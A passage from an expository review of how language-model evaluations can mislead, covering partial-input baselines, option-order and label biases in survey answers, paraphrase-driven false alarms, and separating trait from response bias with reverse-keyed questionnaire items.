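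In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the experiment with newer models and without worked examples. All 12 models scored well above chance. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC questions correctly from the options alone. Reasoning before answering raised options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

The researchers then classified the strategies in 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models. Some strategies were superficial. On a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose a car engine because it grouped the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, as kitchen items. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated implausible options or guessed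 the missing question. On ARC, guessed questions matched the original 83% of the time when the model's answer was correct and 9% of the time when it was wrong.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, as with the judges swayed by invented labels. Balepur and colleagues treat the reasoning as tentative evidence, although the models did mention in their reasoning cues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options.

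### Visual benchmarks without the images

Recent models also answer many questions about images they have not been given. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports a "mirage-score", which is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks, including one in radiology and one in microscopy.

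The mirage-score, which divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without them on four-option questions. Its mirage-score is 75%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model is 55 points above chance with images and 35 points above chance without them, a ratio of 64%. That would still be a serious problem for the benchmark.

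Video benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 58% and 64% on three of them without the video. *MMGist* (2026) reports a text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can answer correctly when part of the item is withheld. The model may use general knowledge, such as the rough height of a refrigerator, or it may exploit a regularity in the benchmark. For example, in one set of questions about which object is closer, books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that included them.

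An average can also hide large differences between tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared scores with and without images on a set of spatial tasks. Removing the images barely changed scores on some tasks but lowered them by up to 60 points on others. Many of the scores that held up came from models that gave the same answer every time, and that answer was frequently the correct one.

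### Whether the model uses the cue

A successful partial-input test shows that a cue is available, but not that a model given the whole item relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues tested for reliance by splitting test pairs into "easy" ones, which their word-count classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three standard models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But a model that only copied the classifier would have scored zero on the hard pairs.

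In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models trained on whole items ignore the premise. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on whole SNLI pairs, and it scored 91%. A second copy, trained on the hypotheses alone, scored 70%. They then chose pairs whose label a simpler or partial-input model could predict, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false when the premise placed her in a green field, but true after they moved her to the Sahara.

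On 300 rewritten SNLI pairs, the full model averaged 73% across the six changes of label. It did best when a false sentence became true (90%) and worst when a sentence that might be true became definitely true (42%). So it usually used the premise, even though it could often have labeled its training examples correctly without it.

Researchers run partial-input tests in two ways. Gururangan and colleagues trained a new classifier on part of the input, which gives information about the dataset. Balepur and colleagues gave an existing model an incomplete prompt, which shows how that model behaves, but only in an unusual situation. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that an unchanged answer to an incomplete input is therefore hard to interpret. The model may ignore the missing part even when it is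 present, or it may be reacting oddly to the gap.

Some researchers recommend replacing part of a test item instead of removing it. When the item is a sentence pair, they replace its premise with one from another pair. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "true" or "false" should change its answer. Across ten datasets, they found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset. In some cases, giving GPT-3 more worked examples made its answers more accurate but less sensitive to the swap.

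### Why a failed test is not a clean result

A partial-input test can also miss a cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an artificial dataset. They made three copies of each SNLI pair, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A classifier that sees only the hypotheses can do no better than chance, because each hypothesis appears once with every label, but one that also sees the premises can get every pair right by reading the label there.

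A test on the premises alone would expose this trick, so the researchers designed another version with a code word in each sentence. Neither word alone reveals the label, but the combination does, so a test that withholds either sentence can't detect the pattern.

Real data contain milder cases. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI when given only the hypotheses. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. One of these pairs had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera". People in the training captions often smile at cameras, although the noun itself doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

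A low score on such a test shows only that the tested models found few usable shortcuts in the rest of the item. Without the scans, models correctly answered only 2–10% of the open-ended questions in *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about medical scans. The paper presents this as confirmation that its designers had largely removed the shortcuts, but a model trained on similar questions might find more. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* describes such a case, in which training on 10,000 questions from the same templates as a video benchmark raised a model's score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

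### Blanking the statement

Personality items have no correct answers, but an evaluator can still delete the statement, keep the instructions and answer scale, and check whether the model gives the same answers as it did to the complete items. This extends the test by analogy from exams to questionnaires, and the exam results do not indicate how large the effect would be.

Suppose a model's average answer to ten statements is 4.1 on a five-point agreement scale, and its average answer to a blank is 3.9. The midpoint $m$ is 3. The share of the agreement that appears without any content is

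$$\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{blank}} - m}{\bar{x}_{\text{full}} - m} = \frac{3.9 - 3}{4.1 - 3} = \frac{0.9}{1.1} \approx 82\%$$

If all ten items are forward-keyed, the model scores 41 out of 50 with the statements and would score 39 with an empty line in place of each one. Anyone who reports the 41 as a sign of agreeableness needs to explain why removing the statements would lower the score by only two points.

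The averages alone don't establish that the model ignores the statements. It might give 5 to five of them and 3.2 on average to the rest, which also makes 4.1. The statements would then have a clear effect on individual answers, even though they hardly move the total. The evaluator should therefore compare the blank with each item separately, using the full distribution over the options. One suitable measure is the total variation distance

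$$d = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left| D_{\text{full}}(k) - D_{\text{blank}}(k) \right|$$

where $D(k)$ is the probability of option $k$. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. A model that always answers 4 and one that answers 3 or 5 with equal probability have the same mean, but the distance between them is 1.

Elazar and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a questionnaire with no statement is a strange prompt. A model might otherwise reply that the statement is missing, but an evaluator who accepts only the numbers 1 to 5 would not see this. It helps to record how much probability the model gives to the valid options, and to try several replacements for the statement, such as a dash or a string of nonsense. If these produce very different answers, there is no single baseline to subtract. The model may also use the instructions and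 the scale to infer what kind of statement is missing, just as Mixtral inferred the question about decay. In that case, its answer would partly reflect the statement it inferred.

The 82% does not measure how much of the original score came from bias, because a model might agree by default only when it has nothing to evaluate. The check can also miss bias. A program that chooses the midpoint for a blank and "agree strongly" for any statement would pass, although it never uses the content. Detecting that program requires statements with opposite meanings.

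The same check works for choice tasks. If a model picks option B just as often after the evaluator deletes the descriptions of both lotteries, its choices are poor evidence of an appetite for risk. The option's label or its position could be causing the preference, and the evaluator can find out which by reordering and relabelling the options.

### Predicting the keying from the wording

Reverse-keyed items catch a program that always agrees, but they can introduce a cue of their own. If every reverse-keyed statement in a ten-item scale contained "not" or "rarely" and no forward-keyed statement did, a program would score 50 out of 50 by strongly disagreeing with statements that contain either word and strongly agreeing with the rest.

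An evaluator can look for such cues by adapting the kind of word-count classifier that Gururangan and colleagues used. The classifier predicts from each statement's wording whether it is forward-keyed or reverse-keyed. Because questionnaires are short, the evaluator should train it on all the items except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for every item. In the Item Pool's 50-item questionnaire, 26 items are forward-keyed, so always guessing "forward" would be right 52% of the time. For emotional stability alone, always guessing "reverse" would be right for eight of the ten items, which leaves little room to show that using the wording improves the predictions.

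Items written by a model or from a template deserve particular suspicion. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that labels could also be predicted from the hypothesis alone when language models wrote the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so different models seem to leave similar cues in their text. Templates can be worse. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that in one part of a benchmark testing whether models recognise unanswerable questions, the text alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly (an AUC of 1), because the designers had made the unanswerable ones by removing options or using standard wording.

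High classifier accuracy doesn't always indicate a fault in the questionnaire. The word "insult" predicts reverse keying on an agreeableness scale because insulting people is disagreeable, and a respondent should react to that word. The classifier is more informative when it uses only sentence length and words with little content of their own, such as "not", "rarely" and "always".

If words such as "not" predict the keying, deleting the items that contain them may not help. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every false sentence with "no" from SNLI would leave the word mostly in the other two classes and so create a new cue. They suggest balancing cues across the labels instead. For a questionnaire, this means writing some forward-keyed items with a negation, such as "I do not ignore people who need help", and some reverse-keyed items without one. The balanced items also show whether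 a model was using the cue, because a model that reacts only to "not" will disagree with a kind statement that contains it.

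## Changing the order, labels and wording of the options

If a model picks the risky lottery only because it is option B, it should pick the safe one when the two swap places. Researchers have run this kind of test on opinion polls, value surveys and a census form, changing the order, labels or wording of the options.

### A census form for 43 models

The American Community Survey is a yearly questionnaire from the US Census Bureau. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 25 of its multiple-choice questions to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions covered topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people who took the survey in 2019.

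Each prompt gave a question and its lettered options and ended with "Answer:". The researchers read the answers from next-token probabilities, using Santurkar and colleagues' method. To measure how evenly a model spread its answers over $k$ options, they used normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log k}$$

It is 0 when one option gets all the probability and 1 when every option gets the same.

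With the options in their official order, the entropy of people's answers varied greatly between questions. It was close to 1 for the question about sex, since the population splits almost evenly, and low for whether the person had given birth in the past year, since most people answer "No". The entropy of the models' answers hardly varied between questions, but it did vary between models, rising with the number of parameters. This made the researchers suspect that something other than the content of the questions was producing the answers.

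### A-bias and the adjusted response

They then shuffled the options but kept the letters in alphabetical order, so that each answer appeared beside each letter. For questions with up to six options, they ran every order (720 prompts for a six-option question). They capped the number of orders at 5,000 for questions with more options, and at 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost.

A-bias is the average probability of the label A over these orders, minus the share it would get from a model with no preference among labels:

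$$\text{A-bias} = \bar{P}(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

The adjusted response is each answer's probability averaged over the same orders, regardless of the letter beside it. Suppose a model answers a two-option question about a person's sex as follows.

| Order of the options | Probability of A | Probability of "male" |
|---|---|---|
| A is "male", B is "female" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A is "female", B is "male" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
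| Average | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The A-bias is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the adjusted share for "male" is 0.55. An evaluator who tried only the first order would report 80% male, and one who tried only the second would report 30%. The largest possible A-bias is 0.5 with two options and 0.8 with five, so A-bias values are not directly comparable between questions with different numbers of options.

All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. Models trained to follow instructions had about as much A-bias as base models, which lack that training.

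### The letter or the position

In these runs A always came first, so the preference could have been for the letter or for the top of the list. To separate the two, the researchers also shuffled the letters for some of the open models, so that a prompt might list "B. Male" above "A. Female". Both letter and position affected the answers to most questions, but the letter did so more often. Larger models had less position bias, while letter bias remained common at every size.

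The researchers guessed that models favour "A" because so many English sentences begin with it. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which starts even more sentences, and the small models switched their preference to I. When they instead used letters with similar frequencies in English, such as R, S and N, letter bias became somewhat less common but position bias increased. An evaluator who relabels the options therefore still needs to reorder them.

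### Nearly uniform answers

After the adjustment, base models of every size gave almost uniform answers to every question. The models had differed in the official order mostly because of their label and position biases.

A uniform adjusted response can be misleading, because a program that always prints A produces the same result as a model that assigns equal probability to every option. On a question with $k$ options, each answer appears beside A in $1/k$ of the orders, so the program's adjusted response is exactly $1/k$ for every answer. The results for individual orders distinguish the two. On a two-option question, the model gives each answer about 50% in both orders, while the program gives it 100% in one order and 0% in the other.

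A strong label bias can also hide a real preference. Suppose the log odds of an answer are $x + b$ when it is labelled A and $x - b$ when it is labelled B, where $x$ comes from the content and $b$ from the label. With $x = 1$ and no label bias, the model would choose the answer 73% of the time. With $b = 4$, it would choose the answer 99.3% of the time under label A and 4.7% under label B, which averages to 52%. The adjusted response can therefore differ from what the model would have answered without the bias. This is unlikely to explain the whole census result, because the larger base models were often close to uniform even in the official order.

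Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but they did not consistently move closer to people's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the distance between a model's adjusted response $R$ and the census $C$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(R \,\|\, C) = \sum_i R_i \log \frac{R_i}{C_i}$$

The measure of difference between two distributions is zero when they are identical and grows quickly when a model gives probability to answers that few people choose. On average, every model's answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to the answers of the US population or of any state. GPT-4's answers came closest to people's, but they were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

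The choice of distance measure affects how bad such a result looks. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts on a security survey and found that the models gave too much probability to rare options. Their agreement with the experts looked high on one measure but was much lower on another that penalises this error more.

Census questions are also an odd test of a model's leanings because they ask about a person the prompt never describes, so a model can reasonably spread its probability over several answers. The researchers tried eight other prompts, including one that told the model to answer as if it lived in a US household, and got similar results from the open models. They also had models fill in the whole form one question at a time. A classifier could tell these forms from real census records with more than 90% accuracy,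 whether or not the options were shuffled.

### Whose opinions do the answers match?

The census study was partly a response to two evaluations from 2023 of whose views models reflect. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to Pew Research Center polls with those of 60 American demographic groups. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison with national populations in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*.

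Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparisons on roughly 1,500 questions from the American polls and 2,300 from the international ones. For every model, the groups that seemed closest to it were usually those whose answers were spread most evenly across the options.

An invented example shows why. A model gives 50% to each answer of a yes/no question. One group splits 60 to 40 and another 90 to 10. The KL divergence is

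$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.02$$

for the first group and 0.51 for the second, so the model seems far closer to the first. The result would be the same if the first group split 40 to 60. A high alignment score of this kind doesn't even reveal which side the model is on.

This explanation fits several of the original findings. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. In these polls, those were the income, political and religious groups whose answers were spread most evenly across the options. The models seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and these groups had the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital status groups, respectively.

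The original comparison is still correct as a description, because a model that spreads its answers evenly does produce output closest to that of groups that do the same. The dispute is about whether that closeness is evidence about the model's opinions or its training data.

The uniformity explanation also has gaps. Before the adjustment, it did not fit Llama 2 70B Chat or the two Llama 3 Instruct models, which were trained with the most computation of those tested. The critics left OpenAI's models out of the opinion-poll comparison because of cost, yet *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists both original studies as using no open-source models. Santurkar and colleagues had found that models trained on human feedback shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that response biases could have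 caused this shift, but they did not show it for those models.

### Comparison with people's reactions

Order and wording affect people's answers too. In written surveys, people tend to favour options near the top, and they answer differently when asked about forbidding something instead of not allowing it. If models' answers shifted in the same way, models might at least be realistic stand-ins for human respondents.

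In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families on 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew polls. In some pairs, the second version had a change that shifts people's answers, such as reversed options, an added "don't know" option or a leading phrase. In others, it had only typing errors or scrambled letters, which people usually read without trouble. Each model answered each version 50 times.

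No model reacted like people to all five kinds of change. When the researchers reversed the options, the three base models shifted in the same direction as people, but four of the six models with further training shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Harmless errors significantly changed every model's answers on at least some sets of questions. On one set of two-option questions, scrambling the inner letters of words lowered the rate at which GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A by 29 points, while adding a leading phrase such as "wouldn't you agree" raised it by less than 6 points.

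Tjuatja and colleagues did not give their altered questions to people. They relied on earlier surveys for the human pattern, so they compared the direction in which answers changed but not the size of the change. They also found that how well a model matched people's opinions was a poor guide to whether it reacted to the alterations as people do. Two versions of GPT-3.5 matched the Pew respondents almost equally well but reacted very differently to the altered questions.

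### Written answers, reasoning and sampling

The census study measured A-bias in first-token probabilities, and Wang and colleagues had found that these can disagree with the answer a model then writes. A strong preference for A in the first token may therefore be absent from the written text. *Look at the Text* describes instruction-tuned models as more robust at multiple choice "than you think", and reports that written answers generally scored better than first tokens on MMLU. An order test only tests the kind of answer it uses, so evaluators should run it on the kind they score. Written answers can have the same problem, however. Tjuatja and colleagues let their models explain themselves before choosing and saw little change in behaviour.

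Libovický used 143 questions from the World Values Survey to measure how much the prompt and the decoding method affect models' answers. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024, gave either a number alone or a justification followed by a number. They answered in both formats with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with sampling, which draws the next token at random from the more probable ones. The table shows the mean squared difference from American respondents' average answers, with all scales rescaled to 0–1.

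| Model | Prompt | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Number only | 0.098 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3 | Reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Mistral | Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | Number only | 0.165 | 0.059 |
| EuroLLM | Reasoning first | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Number only | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.062 |

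For comparison, the difference between American and British respondents was 0.009, and the difference between German and Iranian respondents was 0.069. With reasoning, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to one another when its answers were sampled, but much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians when it used greedy decoding.

Sampling reduced the difference in all eight rows. Averaging may explain part of this, because a greedy answer is a single point on the scale while the human average usually falls between two points. Libovický recommends reasoning prompts with at least 100 samples per question; most earlier studies took between one and ten. Reasoning helped three of the models when combined with sampling, but it doubled EuroLLM's distance from the Americans.

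A model can also match people's average answers but differ from them in how its answers correlate. Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent and calculated how strongly every pair of answers correlated across conversations. The distance between the correlation patterns of two human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The distance between a model and the Americans ranged from 1.17 to 2.13, and Mistral's was 1.62 in the set-up where its averages matched best. The models' answers often correlated more strongly than people's. Each conversation contained the whole questionnaire, so a model could have carried a response habit from one answer to the next. This measure can't distinguish such a habit from consistent values.

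### Paraphrases and false alarms

Rewording the questions also creates a statistical problem. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes. Each shopper read several paraphrases of a customer's wish to buy sneakers or boots and said whether the product interested them.

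To check for false alarms, the researchers split 50 paraphrases about sneakers in half and compared the halves as if they described different products. A sound test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of such comparisons. With 50 shoppers, five paraphrases and five repeats, the sign test, a standard method that counts how many respondents lean each way, found a difference in 35% to 71% of comparisons for nine of the ten models, while the tenth always said yes.

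The sign test assumes that the shoppers are independent. But a phrase that makes one simulated shopper more willing to buy tends to have the same effect on the others, so 50 of them can agree just because they read the same words. Helm and Priebe instead average the difference between the two products over all shoppers, separately for each paraphrase. They then flip the signs of these averages at random many times and count how often the overall mean is at least as far from zero as the original. This treats each paraphrase as one piece of evidence, and it reduced the false alarm rate to between 2% and 7%.

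This also makes new paraphrases more useful than repeats. With 50 shoppers and 100 queries per shopper for each product, the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a significant difference between sneakers and boots in 49% of runs with 5 paraphrases and 20 repeats, and in all runs with 20 paraphrases and 5 repeats. Part of this gain comes from the significance test, since five paraphrases allow only 32 combinations of signs.

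The experiment used product messages, but the same problem can arise in a questionnaire. Asking an item a thousand times in the same words gives a precise estimate for those words only. The result may also not hold for another model. The 8-billion-parameter Mistral model leaned towards sneakers, while the Qwen model of the same size leaned towards boots.

### Instructions that have nothing to do with the question

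Text outside the item can also affect which option a model chooses. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts (general instructions that precede a question) that changed a model's behaviour without mentioning the task. A language model wrote the candidates, and a filter rejected any that contained words from the subject. The researchers tested the rest and had the language model rewrite the most effective ones over three rounds.

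Researchers searched for indirect prompts that would make a model choose option A as often as possible. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It chose A on 92.2% when directly told to always pick the first answer. Three smaller models chose A on 64% to 70% of the questions with the indirect prompts.

These prompts were partly related to their purpose, because the researchers asked for themes of primacy, or being first. Prompts made of meaningless text got the 27-billion-parameter model to choose A only 57% of the time. Prompts that had raised accuracy lost most of their benefit when the researchers tried them on other models and tasks. An evaluator is unlikely to write such a prompt by accident. The experiment also used exam questions, whose content counteracts the cue more than the content of opinion items does. It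 is therefore sensible to repeat a questionnaire under several ordinary system prompts.

### Evidence on newer models

The models in the census study date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models, including reasoning models, can still be extremely biased towards one answer on yes/no questions. Some lean towards yes and others towards no, so evaluators cannot apply the same correction to all of them.

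*GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is disputed. In one experiment it cites, GPT-4 chose the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over 32 versions of the prompt solved the problem. Telling a model that the options are in random order, or asking it to reason step by step, does not reliably remove the bias. If a model is available only through an interface that returns text, the review considers reordering the options the only workable remedy.

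In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved Phi-3-mini's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The model favoured later options, and the paper suggests that its small size, under four billion parameters, may be one reason. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) lists several audits in which order, wording or labels changed the results of moral and political tests, but also one in which models were somewhat more consistent on questions about values, except on controversial topics.

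Near-uniform answers are not a fixed property of language models either. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found that giving GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a persona brought their answers closer to people's. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained models on real survey results, which made them better at predicting answers from new countries and to new questions. But a model's predictions of how Germans answer a poll do not reveal any opinions of its own.

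None of these studies repeats the census experiment on a leading model of 2026, so anyone who wants to know such a model's A-bias on a particular questionnaire has to measure it. Software makes this fairly easy. *QSTN* (2025) describes a tool that automatically reorders the options, changes their labels and rephrases the questions.

### What averaging leaves in place

A five-option item has 120 possible orders, so testing every order on a 50-item questionnaire would take 6,000 prompts. Rotating the options puts each one in each position once and takes only 250 prompts. But on a Likert scale, most of these orders look strange, with "agree strongly" next to "disagree", which could itself affect the answers. Many evaluators therefore use just two orders. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), for example, keeps the numbers in place and reverses the labels beside them.

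Averaging scores from the original and reversed orders can make a program falsely appear neutral. On a five-point scale, a program that always picks the first option scores 1 in one order and 5 in the other, which averages to the midpoint of 3. Reporting both scores reveals this pattern. Reversing the scale cannot reveal that a program always picks the middle option, because that option stays in the same place and the program scores 3 both times.

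Averaging over every order removes the effect of order from the mean, but any remaining preference may not come from the item's content. The 0.55 for "male" might come from the word being more common than "female" in the training data. A program that always chooses the longest option would also give the same answer in every order. Repeating the shuffled prompts without the question can reveal some of these biases.

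Reordering and relabelling the options would not remove a tendency to agree. For example, a program that always picks "agree strongly", wherever it appears, has an A-bias of exactly zero over all orders, and its adjusted response gives 100% to that answer.

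## Reverse-keyed items and the separation of trait from response bias

A program that always picks "agree strongly" will agree both that it worries about things and that it keeps its cool. Meyer and colleagues used such contradictions to estimate how much of a respondent's answers comes from the trait and how much from response bias. They applied the method to 56 language models and 20,993 people.

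### Splitting the answers

The method assumes that respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ is a sum:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The midpoint of the scale is $m$, and the keying $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward-keyed item and $-1$ for a reverse-keyed one. The trait $\theta_i$ is on the same scale as the answers. The bias $b_i$ is positive for a respondent who leans towards the high end of the scale and negative for one who leans towards the low end. The last term is noise. A strong trait raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed ones, whereas bias moves both in the same direction.

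Over many items the noise averages out. The mean forward answer $F$ and the mean reverse answer $R$, taken before any recoding, are then

$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting $R$ from $F$ cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait, which gives the two estimates:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose a respondent has a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8, before recoding, on a five-point neuroticism scale. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and the bias estimate is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. Using only the forward-keyed items would give a score of 4.2, that of a rather neurotic respondent, while using only the recoded reverse-keyed items would give 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, that of a rather calm one.

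Mixed keying removes the bias from a score only if the two kinds of item are equally common. If a proportion $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the mean score after recoding is

$$\theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

A bias of 1.0 still adds 0.6 to the mean of a ten-item scale if two items are reverse-keyed, and subtracts 0.6 if eight are. The Item Pool's ten-item emotional stability scale has eight reverse-keyed items. The program that always answers "Very Accurate" has a bias of 2, so its mean on this scale is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and its total is 18. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian attitudes in language models, relies on the mixed polarity of its 15 survey datasets to avoid many response biases, but that protection depends on how balanced each dataset is.

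Even a perfectly balanced score can mislead. The "Very Accurate" program and a program that answers at random would both get a trait estimate of 3, though neither has a moderate personality. The random program would also get a bias estimate of zero. Another problem is that the formula ignores the ends of the scale. A respondent with a trait of 5 and a bias of 1 would need to answer 6 to the forward-keyed items. Because the scale stops at 5, this respondent answers 5 to those items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones, which gives a trait estimate of 4.5 and a bias estimate of 0.5, both too low.

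The method also applies to choice tasks, where a lottery problem is forward-keyed if option B is the risky one and reverse-keyed if option A is.

### Variation among models and among people

To find out whether respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias, Meyer and colleagues correlated $F$ with $R$ across respondents. They assume that trait and bias are independent, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. Each mean then has the variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and their covariance is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$, because the trait enters the two means with opposite signs. The correlation is therefore

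$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

and rearranging it gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

If respondents differed only in trait, $r$ would be −1 and the share would be 0%. If they differed only in bias, $r$ would be +1 and the share would be 100%.

The researchers used the 300-item personality inventory on which five models had given the same answer to every item. It has 60 items for each of five traits, and 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. The table shows $r$ for all the models, for the 51 that varied their answers, and for the people.

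| Trait | 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

People who agreed more with statements about worrying agreed less with statements about staying calm, whereas models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Without the five constant models, the estimate for models is still about 78–87%. Leftover noise would pull the estimates for both models and people towards 50%, so it can't have created the gap.

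Most models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint, but some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. The researchers therefore doubt that training models to please users explains these biases, since that should make all the models lean towards agreement. The biases were also fairly stable within a model, especially within one inventory, so they aren't noise.

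### How bias alone produces a high alpha

Anything that makes a questionnaire's items vary together raises Cronbach's alpha, though evaluators often take a high alpha as a sign that the questionnaire measures something real in a model. After recoding, a forward-keyed item has the expected score $\theta + b$ and a reverse-keyed item has $\theta - b$, where $\theta$ is the trait and $b$ is the response bias. The covariance of two items is therefore $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ if they are keyed in the same direction and $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$ if they are not.

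In a hypothetical group of models, all have the same level of the trait and differ only in bias. If noise limits the correlation between two items with the same keying to 0.6, two items with opposite keying correlate at −0.6. For a ten-item scale, counting the pairs of each kind gives the following values.

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Mean correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
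| 1 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.67 |

An alpha of 0.7 usually counts as acceptable, so a scale with one reverse-keyed item would pass easily even though the models do not differ in the trait. If the same models differed only in the trait, alpha would be 0.94 in every row.

Expressed as a proportion, the first column is what Meyer and colleagues call response orthogonality, the share of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. It ranges from 0 to 0.5 because, on a scale with only reverse-keyed items, the bias again pushes every item the same way.

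The analysis covered 29 instruments, each a scale or task for a single trait. Five came from the personality inventory, and 24 came from a battery of questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk that 1,507 people had taken. Across the instruments, the mean correlation between items fell almost linearly as response orthogonality rose ($r = -0.95$). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, this correlation averaged 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the correlation was near zero and alpha turned negative, reaching −0.52 on one gambling task.

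In people, consistency also fell as response orthogonality rose, but much less steeply ($r = -0.41$). People's answers were less consistent than the models' on the one-sided instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones, where only a trait can produce consistency.

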